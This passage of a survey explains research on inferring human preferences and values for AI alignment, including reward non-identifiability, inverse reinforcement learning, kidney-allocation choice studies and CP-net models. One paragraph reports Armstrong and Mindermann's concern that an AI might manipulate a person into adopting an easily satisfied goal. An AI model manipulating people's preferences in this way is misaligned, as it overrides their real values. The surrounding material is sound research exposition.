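1. Any pair that fits produces the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
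2. Given the policy, a few more instructions produce each degenerate pair. "Do this, whatever the rewards" is one example.

A sensible pair must also specify how the person errs, when, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a standard of rationality, which people disagree about both within and between cultures.

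This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, and small differences in length can matter. Under a common form of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible pair were among the shortest, a few bits could be enough to select it. The result also assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code.

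The backwards planner is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Adding two minus signs turns a sensible pair into its double, and adding two more turns it back. The pair and its double therefore have nearly the same length, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. Counting the program's running time does not make the purely habitual pair any more complex. Counting only the reward function favours the reward of zero, and counting only the planner favours the one that takes the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but somebody could construct others that split the complexity evenly.

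### Assumptions about how people err

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, since they concern what counts as a sensible choice or a likely wish.

The most common assumption in machine learning, which underlies the Bradley-Terry rule, is that people usually choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. This excludes the backwards planner, but if the commuter carries her umbrella out of habit on days she knows will be dry, the learner infers that she likes carrying it. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This works if the model includes the person's actual biases.

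Evidence about how a person decides could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident play that his hand is even better. The two explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win, so she calls in both cases. If we could see that her estimate of who would win depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, and nobody can simply read that from a brain.

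Another approach is to infer values from other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that most people have never had occasion to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. We can still predict it, because a scorpion threatens their health, which we know they value. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values are connected in this way, and proposes a formula for the value V of an outcome *o*:

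V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference she expects *o* to make to another outcome xᵢ, weighted by how much she values xᵢ. For the commuter's umbrella, r is −1. When she thinks the chance of rain is 80%, the umbrella's impact on staying dry is 8, so its total value is 7. At 5%, the impact is 0.5 and the total value is −0.5.

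A learner that knows these connections can make predictions about new situations. If the commuter wants to stay dry, she will probably also value a covered walkway. Reasoning from means back to ends is riskier. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and an observer infers that she wants to avoid the flu, but she might have gotten it because her employer insisted.

This still requires a normative assumption, that people pursue their ends sensibly given their beliefs. If we reversed both Miriam's planner and all of her values, the connections between them would still hold. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as whether it should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks smoking is harmless.

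### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Even if the commuter were perfectly rational, we couldn't identify their reward function from their choices on ordinary mornings. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's actions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this field and its counterpart in economics, and explains how much of the reward function can be recovered.

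In the standard model, a person in state *s* takes action *a*, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to state *s′* with probability P(s′|s, a). She multiplies rewards by a discount factor β for each step that she has to wait. Now choose any function *h* that assigns a number to each state. The following reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour as r:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) P(s′|s, a) − h(s),

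where the sum runs over all the states *s′* that might come next. Each step adds a bonus for the state she enters, and the next step takes the same bonus away again. Over time, everything cancels except −h for the state she started in, and no action can change that.

This formula turns one explanation for carrying an umbrella, a constant wish to stay dry, into another, a preference about umbrellas that depends on the forecast. Suppose that carrying the umbrella has a reward of −1 and getting wet has a reward of −10. Let *h* be −10 for being wet and 0 for every other state, and ignore discounting within a day. Under the new rewards, being wet has a reward of 0, and carrying the umbrella still has a reward of −1. Leaving it at home has a reward of −8 on a morning with an 80% chance of rain and −0.5 on a morning with a 5% chance. De Font-Reaulx warns of a similar error, in which a program infers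 from Miriam's getting vaccinated that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

The two reward functions agree only while forecasts predict rain as accurately as before. If the commuter knows that an 80% forecast of rain is wrong and the day will be dry, the reward function based on staying dry favours leaving the umbrella at home, but the other still gives a penalty of 8 for leaving it.

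Economists often deal with this by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, which set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. The assumption is reasonable there, but it can mislead elsewhere. Suppose a learner sets the reward to zero both for leaving the umbrella at home and for arriving at work, wet or dry. It will conclude that carrying the umbrella is worth 7 after a rain warning and −0.5 otherwise. These values fit her behaviour perfectly but give the wrong answer when the forecast is wrong.

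Another solution is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Mornings with a wrong forecast provide a second environment for the commuter. But she has to know that the environment has changed, and the learner's model of her has to include that knowledge. Economists commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which would hide the difference between someone who doesn't mind rain and someone who doesn't trust forecasts.

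If researchers know the rewards, they can instead infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

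Some predictions don't require the true reward function. If the commuter's umbrella became heavier, both of her possible reward functions would predict the same change in her behaviour, because the link between forecasts and rain would not change. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning on data from 110 million trips to recommend routes in Google Maps, improving route quality by 16–24%. A route planner mostly has to predict choices on roads much like those in its data. An AI system that changes the world on people's behalf is more likely to need the right reward function.

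### Acting on several possible rewards

When several reward functions remain, most methods simply pick one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set and choosing whatever does best in the worst case. If F is the set of reward functions that fit, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing *x* when the true reward function is *r*, the learner chooses the *x* that minimises

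max L(r, x), taken over all r in F.

Suppose the commuter's assistant knows that the forecast on her phone is wrong and the day will be dry, but doesn't know which of her two reward functions is right. The assistant should pack the umbrella, because packing it makes her only 1 point worse off if she just wants to stay dry, while leaving it out makes her 7 points worse off if her preference depends on the forecast.

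Lazzati and Metelli tried their approach on a simulated person who assigned values to three objects along a road. The learner had six pieces of information about her preferences and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The reward functions consistent with the information gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked one of those reward functions arbitrarily, it could have been wrong by about 1.64.

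The range included both positive and negative answers, so it didn't show which way she preferred to steer. But it did limit how large the learner's error could be, and the learner could use that limit to decide whether to ask for more information. The limit is guaranteed only if the true reward function is in the set. If the learner wrongly assumes that she never makes mistakes, it may exclude her real values and still report a small worst-case error. If it allows every planner, the set contains every reward function and the worst case is hardly informative.

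### Preferences about preferences

Some of the missing assumptions could come from the person herself. In later posts on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong proposed taking account of people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, the commuter may be happy for the weather to affect whether she carries an umbrella, but wish that a symbol on her phone didn't affect it.

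A learner can use meta-preferences to sort the conditions it finds in someone's choices. If the person endorses a condition, the learner can count it as part of what she values, and if she would rather be without it, as part of the planner. A diner would probably endorse letting her main course affect her choice of wine, but not letting her hunger affect how she treats the waiter, even if a learner could predict both effects equally well.

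Armstrong's posts also discuss preferences that depend on circumstances. Turning these into rewards requires care, because wanting something under a condition is different from wanting the condition. Suppose an AI gives the commuter 1 point whenever she carries an umbrella after a rain warning, and 0 otherwise. It could raise her score by sending her false rain warnings. A CP-net avoids this mistake because the forecast has its own table, and the umbrella's table compares only options with the same forecast.

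However, meta-preferences can be as unstable as other preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Meta-preferences can also be conditional. Someone may wish in the morning that she didn't want cake in the evening, then wish in the evening that she worried less about cake. A learner needs another assumption to decide which wish counts.

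An AI system might have an incentive to change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can make a person pursue a new goal, as manipulative advertisements do to a mild degree. If the AI thinks there is even a small chance that her new behaviour shows her true values, it may expect to do better by giving her a goal that is very easy to satisfy. They suggest detecting this by checking whether the AI has led her to act badly by the standard of her original reward function, but this requires knowing that function.

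### Learning how people weigh a list of values

Some recent systems make the problem easier by starting with a list of named values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first learns how well each option serves each value, using comparisons that people make on one value at a time. The program then uses each person's choices to learn how much weight that person gives to each value.

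In one example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a longer route by motorway. The scores are negative because they measure costs.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient and she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. An observer who inferred her most important value from this choice alone would get it wrong. The choice shows only that she gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. The weights also depend on the units, so measuring efficiency in minutes instead of hours would make its weight 60 times smaller without changing what she values.

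The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, that people add up the values' weighted scores, and that they choose rationally. These assumptions fix the planner and restrict the reward function before any choices are observed, so the method addresses a narrower problem than Armstrong and Mindermann's.

The same group had already tested a related method on real data in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), using a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices, namely saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better on only one of these measures, they left the program to determine which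 route was more comfortable.

With a single set of weights for everyone, the program matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. It put nearly all the weight on comfort, possibly because it could define comfort itself in 28% of the comparisons. With three groups, it matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. The program had no information about why people were travelling, but business travellers were about 2.4 times as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group.

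This pattern suggests that the groups are real, but not that they differ in values. A business traveller may choose the faster train because her employer is paying, and the cheaper one on holiday. Her weights would then depend on the purpose of the trip, just as the diner's choice of wine depends on her main course. The survey recorded only one purpose for each traveller, so a conditional preference and a lasting difference in values would look the same. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions and learn a policy for each group.

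### Whether preferences can represent values

All these methods assume that a ranking or a score can express a person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues summarise the view they criticise as three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to data about preferences is a sound way to make those systems safe.

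One objection is that preferences leave out what values mean. Someone who calls an act cruel both describes and condemns it, but her preference for a different act keeps only the condemnation. Another objection is that some values may have no common scale. A person choosing between careers in music and medicine might neither prefer one nor be indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, instead of preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

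Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and used preferences in their place. This is some evidence that the field relies heavily on preferences. However, they found the papers by searching for work that cited four well-known papers on training AI systems with human feedback or preferences, which probably made the sample lean towards preferences more than the field as a whole.

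Defenders of preferences can reply that the objection about a common scale applies much less to CP-nets, which can leave pairs unranked, than to scores, which rank every pair. But a CP-net leaves a pair unranked both when the person has no preference and when the learner doesn't know the preference. Defenders can also reply that preferences can concern more than outcomes. Someone can prefer a fair procedure to an unfair one with the same result, and a model can represent that preference if fairness is one of its attributes. But then somebody has to decide what counts as fair before the learner sees any choices, much as the Swiss study had to define what made a train journey comfortable.

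De Font-Reaulx takes a position between the two. He agrees that a utility function loses information, because it can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated but not that her reason is to avoid the flu. He would add such reasons to the model, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what AI systems aim at.

Their proposal still relies partly on preferences. People will disagree about what standards an assistant should follow, and to settle this they will have to compare standards and say which they prefer. The advantage of negotiation is that they can also ask each other why. If the commuter explained that she carries an umbrella because she hates getting wet, someone could tell her that the forecast was wrong.

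## Trying the approach on moral choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant made three choices, each between two patients, and explained the reasons for each choice. The patient descriptions gave six attributes: years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

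The researchers tailored one pair to each participant, so that two attributes the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which people had often changed their answers. Of the 20 participants here, 14 chose patient A in one of these pairs and 12 did so in the other.

### The rules people described

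Half of the participants did not use all the numbers as given. Some treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, so a patient with two children had no advantage over a patient with one. Others counted waiting time only if it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average.

In difficult cases, eight participants based their decision on a single prominent attribute, and four gave each patient points. One of the four gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and a normal weight, and patient B two points, for working hours and time on the waiting list. She said that dependents and years of life mattered more.

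Some of the rules were conditional. Two participants said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. A CP-net could represent this by making the patient's age a parent of the dependents attribute. But age was not one of the six attributes, so a learner given only the descriptions could not have learned the condition.

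Other conditions concerned the pair instead of either patient. One participant gave more weight to waiting time when the two patients were similar in other ways. Another put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. That sounds like a lexicographic rule, but it can lead to a loop. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
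|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A beats B and B beats C, because the years are close each time and the winner has more dependents. But C beats A, because a gap of eight years is too large to ignore. No ranking contains this loop, so CP-nets without cycles, lexicographic trees and ordinary scores cannot express the rule. A learner that uses any of them would treat some of this person's choices as mistakes, even though she followed her rule every time.

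Participants were also less settled than most learning methods assume. During the interview, four changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Many said that weighing the attributes came closest to how they had decided, but they could say only which weights were larger, not how large they were.

The interviews can't confirm that people chose for the reasons they gave. Checking a stated rule against someone's behaviour requires many more than three choices from each person.

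### Transforming each attribute before adding up

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can express many of these rules and fitted it to hundreds of choices per person. It works in two stages. A learned rule first transforms each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". A fixed rule then combines the results and compares the two patients. The probability of choosing patient *x* over patient *y* is

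P(x over y) = σ( Σ hᵢ(xᵢ, x_c) − Σ hᵢ(yᵢ, y_c) ).

Here hᵢ is the transformation for attribute *i*, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry rule. The subscript *c* marks the context, a set of attributes that may affect how the person transforms the others. If dependents are the context, a patient's years of life can count for a lot when she has no dependents and for nothing otherwise.

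Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice. Three of the axioms imply that each patient has a score and that choices depend only on the difference in scores, which excludes the loop above. Two others determine how attributes may interact.

*Noninteractive compositionality* requires that the effect of making two changes to the same patient can be worked out from the effect of each change alone. Suppose a patient has no dependents, would gain ten years and drinks heavily, and that if any one of these were changed for the better, the decision-maker would prefer the new patient to the original 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry rule, the decision-maker should prefer a patient with two of the improvements to the original 88% of the time, whichever two they are.

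Someone who counts years of life only for patients without dependents violates this. Each change alone has the same effect on her choices, but adding a dependent and removing the drinking gives 88%, while adding a dependent and ten more years gives only 73%, because she ignores the years when the patient has a dependent.

*Conditionally interactive compositionality* allows for her preferences because it imposes the same requirement only on changes that keep the context attributes fixed. If the number of dependents is the context, the axiom still applies to changes in years and drinking, but it no longer restricts what happens when the number of dependents changes.

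The resulting model is a generalised additive score in which the context attribute can appear in every table. In CP-net terms, only one attribute may be a parent, and it may be a parent of all the others. This restriction keeps the model small. Four attributes with three values each describe 81 possible patients, so a score with no restrictions needs 80 numbers. A score with one context attribute needs 20, a sum of separate transformations needs eight, and a linear model needs four.

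### How well the model predicted

The data came from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. After the researchers removed repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, the first study had 15 participants with about 383 choices each, and the second had 40 participants with about 330 each. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the choices for training and the rest for testing. They allowed one context attribute and used part of the training data to choose it.

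They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews, with 1,000 choices each. The table gives each method's average accuracy.

| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
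| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |

The two-stage model did at least as well as every alternative, but on real people it beat the linear model, which has no thresholds or conditions, by at most one percentage point. Accuracy varied by five or six points around these averages, so the difference is negligible.

The advantage was larger for the simulated decision-makers, whose rules the researchers knew. The method recovered thresholds such as "more than six years on the waiting list". However, Cousins and colleagues allowed no context attribute in the simulations, so they did not test whether the method can recover a conditional rule.

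In the model fitted to one participant in the first study, extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, against 76% for the linear model and 70% for a decision tree. The two-point gap is weak evidence for the condition, because an accuracy of 78% on about 115 test choices has a standard error of roughly four points. The same condition appeared independently in the decision tree, which makes it somewhat more credible.

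A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it captures how someone decides, because the conditions in her rule seldom affect her choice between a random pair of patients. Suppose that each attribute has two equally likely values, and that a person always favours patients with dependents. If neither patient has dependents, she compares years of life first and then drinking. If both do, she compares drinking first and then years of life. A linear model that gives dependents a weight of 4, years of life a weight of 2 and not drinking a weight of 1 has no conditions, yet it predicts her choice unless both patients have dependents and one would live longer while the other drinks less. That happens in one random pair in 32, so the model would be about 97% accurate and still be wrong about how she weighs years of life against drinking when both patients have dependents.

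Even if the two-stage model had predicted much better than the rest, this would not show that people transform each attribute and then add up, because another process could lead to the same choices. Better evidence would come from giving people many pairs on which the candidate rules disagree, or from showing them their learned rules and asking whether they recognise them. Cousins and colleagues call for user studies to check whether people understand and trust the models. They also describe their axioms as an ideal that real decisions sometimes violate, so a model built on these axioms may be a better description of how someone would like to decide than of how she actually does.

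### Priorities that concern a whole policy

In all these studies, people judged one pair of patients at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some things people care about are not properties of single cases. For example, someone may want a hospital to give each social group a fair share of its kidneys. Whether the next kidney should go to a particular patient then depends on who receives the others.

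Their model starts with policies, each of which says what to do in every possible case. A person has several *priorities*, such as saving the most years of life or treating groups proportionally. Each priority *j* gives every policy *F* a score u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j. The overall value of a policy is the weighted sum

U(F) = Σ ω_j u_j(F).

When someone asks her to choose between two outcomes in one case, she has to turn these judgements of policies into an answer. For each priority, the model takes a background policy, changes only its outcome in this case, and calculates how much better the policy is with one outcome than with the other. It repeats this for every possible background policy and combines the results, for example by averaging them.

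Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two goods and two recipients. Suppose a charity has two food parcels, one for Monday and one for Tuesday, and each goes to household A or household B. The person answering puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping her family, household A.

| Policy | Equality | Family | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One parcel each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
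| Both parcels to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner asks her who should get Monday's parcel. Giving it to A raises equality from 0 to 1 if Tuesday's parcel goes to B, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if Tuesday's also goes to A. The two effects cancel, so equality doesn't favor either answer, and she tends to answer "A" because she slightly prefers her family. She gives the same answer about Tuesday's parcel, and the learner concludes that both should go to A. She values that policy at 0.10, whereas she would have valued splitting the parcels at 0.95.

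More questions of this kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si call a priority *perfectly inseparable* if its effects cancel exactly in every case, and prove that case-by-case comparisons can't identify the weight of such a priority. Any weight below 1 fits the answers. A heavier weight on equality would make her favour A less consistently, but the learner can't distinguish that from a person who cares only about her family and makes more mistakes.

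Proportionality can be perfectly inseparable too, but it need not be. Suppose she wants A to receive 55% of the parcels and B 45%, and scores a policy by the negative sum of squared differences from these shares. Giving both parcels to A scores −0.405, giving both to B scores −0.605, and splitting them scores −0.005. If the other parcel goes to B, choosing A for this one gains 0.6. If the other goes to A, choosing A loses 0.4. On average, choosing A gains 0.1, so she tends to answer "A" both times. Here her answers contain some information about proportionality, but a learner that judges each case separately will wrongly infer that she wants to give everything to A.

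The Bradley-Terry rule gives each outcome in each case a separate score, so it makes this mistake. Flanigan and Si prove that the rule, and others that compare scores in the same way, correspond exactly to a special case of their model. In that special case, every priority judges each decision independently of the rest of the policy, and the person always leans one way or the other. A learner that uses the rule therefore assumes that the person has no priorities about the policy as a whole.

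The difficulty comes from the question as much as from the person. If we treat each parcel's recipient as an attribute, the four possible policies are like the four dinners. Considering equality alone, she prefers A for Monday if Tuesday's parcel goes to B, and B for Monday if Tuesday's goes to A. The same holds with the days reversed, so each attribute is a parent of the other, as for the diner who wanted her wine and main course to match. Asking "who should get Monday's parcel?" is like asking that diner "fish or meat?" without mentioning the wine. If the question also stated who gets Tuesday's parcel, it would become a swap between two policies, and her answer would reveal her concern for equality.

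That works for two parcels, but nobody can keep a policy for thousands of patients in mind while answering a question about two of them. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, translating each into a score for policies, and then using comparisons to learn the weights. They acknowledge that the translation is hard because a phrase such as "a fair share" can have several reasonable formal meanings. Learning the weights of perfectly inseparable priorities would still require questions about more than one case.

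The proof also depends on how people imagine the rest of the policy. It assumes that someone who hears nothing about Tuesday's parcel weighs both possibilities equally. If she assumed that B would receive it, her answer would reflect her wish for equality after all, but the learner would need to know that she had assumed this.

### Letting people say they cannot decide

Participants in the kidney interviews often struggled to choose. One favoured a parent who would gain ten years over a childless patient who would gain 20, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs on at least two of the three comparisons.

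Their model distinguishes two kinds of indecision by adding up the reasons for each option separately. If the reasons for patient A total 0.40 and those for patient B total 0.36, the person has strong reasons to choose either patient and feels conflicted. If the totals are 0.05 and 0.01, she has little reason to choose either and is indifferent. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between the totals, which is 0.04 in both cases. With the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations, the rule predicts that she will choose A about 60% of the time in each case.

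To test the effect of forcing undecided people to answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities, each concerning one attribute. When undecided, these people chose at random, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case.

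Another simulation compared three learners that each chose which questions to ask. The first received forced answers that followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. The second ignored every question the person could not decide. The third let people report conflict or indifference, and used those reports. The results below are for a moderate level of indecision. Error means the sum of the errors in the five weights, with a maximum of 2.

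| Learner | Error after 100 questions | Average value lost after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided answers ignored | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Undecided answers used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The learner that used indecision needed about 25 questions to bring its error below 0.05. An answer of "A" shows that the reasons for A weigh more, but not by how much. "I can't decide" can show that the two sides nearly balance, which limits the weights from both directions. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent. Forced answers did better only at the highest level of indecision, where simulated people were undecided about a large share of the questions.

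Real people may benefit less than the simulated ones, who reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise. A tired participant might say "undecided" to avoid thinking. The learners also chose their own questions, and Flanigan and Si warn that the gains could be smaller with random ones. The simulations used only separable priorities, so they didn't test learning conditional preferences or concerns about a whole policy.

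### When a rule may be broken

Moral rules have exceptions, and an exception is a kind of condition. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the familiar rule against cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people recruited online, each of whom read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer who has dropped his spoon wants to ask for another without queuing again. In another, a customer wants to buy a second soda.

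Participants judged whether cutting in would be acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would make the person cutting in and various people in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave their ratings before their judgements and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference to the judgements.

The share of people who accepted cutting in varied gradually from one scenario to the next. If people had simply applied the rule against cutting in, nearly everyone would have rejected every case. If they had applied it only to those who wanted the queue's main service, such as buying food at the deli, the scenarios would have fallen into two clear groups. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgements.

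Awad and colleagues wanted to represent these judgements in a CP-net, but a CP-net has a preference table for every attribute. Their example is John, who never lets anyone cut in at the airport, but does so elsewhere unless he is running late. The location affects his preference about cutting in, yet he has no relevant preference about whether to be at an airport. Their *SEP-net* therefore has three kinds of variable:

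- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting in. They have no preference tables.
- Evaluation variables hold estimates of the consequences, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be.
- Preference variables work as in a CP-net. Here there is only one, whether cutting in is acceptable.

The net compares outcomes only within the same scenario, so it never ranks a deli above an airport.

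To decide which arrows to draw, the researchers tested whether each variable affected the others. Judgements about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ detectably from each other. The reason for cutting in affected most of the ratings, and most of the ratings were related to the judgements. The exception was the rating of how much the person cutting in would benefit, which suggests that participants thought mainly about how much worse off others would be.

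Awad and colleagues interpret the arrows in terms of fast and slow thinking. They take an arrow straight from the location to the judgement to represent someone who applies a rule without working out the consequences, and a path through the ratings to represent someone who considers the consequences first. But a direct arrow would also appear if people considered a consequence that the ratings left out, such as the risk of missing a flight.

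The arrow from location is doubtful for another reason. The researchers compared four excuses from each location, but the excuses differed between locations. The airport scenarios involved crying babies and departing flights, while the deli scenarios involved spoons and sandwiches. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the excuse. Asking about the same excuse in all three places would have come closer to swapping only the location.

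The net also pools all the participants' answers, so it may not describe any one person's judgements, as with Anna and Ben's dinners. The main analysis draws arrows between variables but does not test whether the net predicts judgements about new scenarios. That test would be the natural next step for a model of when people make exceptions.

### Measuring the distance from an ethical code

Awad and colleagues also suggest measuring how far someone's preferences are from a society's norms, so that a system's designer can intervene when a person or an AI departs too far from those norms. They point to *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018), in which Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues proposed ways to measure the distance between two CP-nets. One net could describe a person's preferences and the other a set of ethical priorities.

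A simple distance counts the pairs of alternatives that the two nets rank in opposite ways, and adds half a point for each pair that only one of them ranks. Suppose a code for drivers says that the bypass is better than the road past the school, whatever the speed. It also says that driving fast is better on the bypass and driving slowly is better past the school. This gives a complete ranking:

bypass-fast ≻ bypass-slow ≻ school-slow ≻ school-fast.

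Two drivers prefer the bypass, other things being equal, which matches the code's ranking. One always prefers to drive fast and the other slowly. Each driver's preferences are separable and leave one pair of options unranked.

| The code ranks | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| bypass-fast over bypass-slow | agrees | disagrees |
| school-slow over school-fast | disagrees | agrees |
| bypass-slow over school-fast | unranked | agrees |
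| bypass-fast over school-slow | agrees | unranked |
| bypass-fast over school-fast | agrees | agrees |
| bypass-slow over school-slow | agrees | agrees |
| **Distance from the code** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Both drivers are 1.5 points from the code, out of a possible six. But one speeds past a school when the bypass is closed, and the other holds up traffic on the bypass. If a designer set the maximum distance from the code low enough to rule out the fast driver, it would rule out the slow one too.

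The distance also doesn't account for how often each choice comes up. When the bypass is open, the fast driver follows the code exactly, while the slow driver departs from it on every trip. Someone who watched them only on those days would think the slow driver had the wrong priorities.

Larger nets soon have too many pairs to compare one by one. The half point for unranked pairs can also mislead. A code that covers only a few matters leaves most pairs unranked, so the measured distance between the code and someone who obeys it completely could still be large.

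Weighting each pair by the harm at stake would distinguish the two drivers. But a CP-net records only which of two alternatives is better, so someone would first have to decide how much worse it is to speed past a school than to drive slowly on a bypass.
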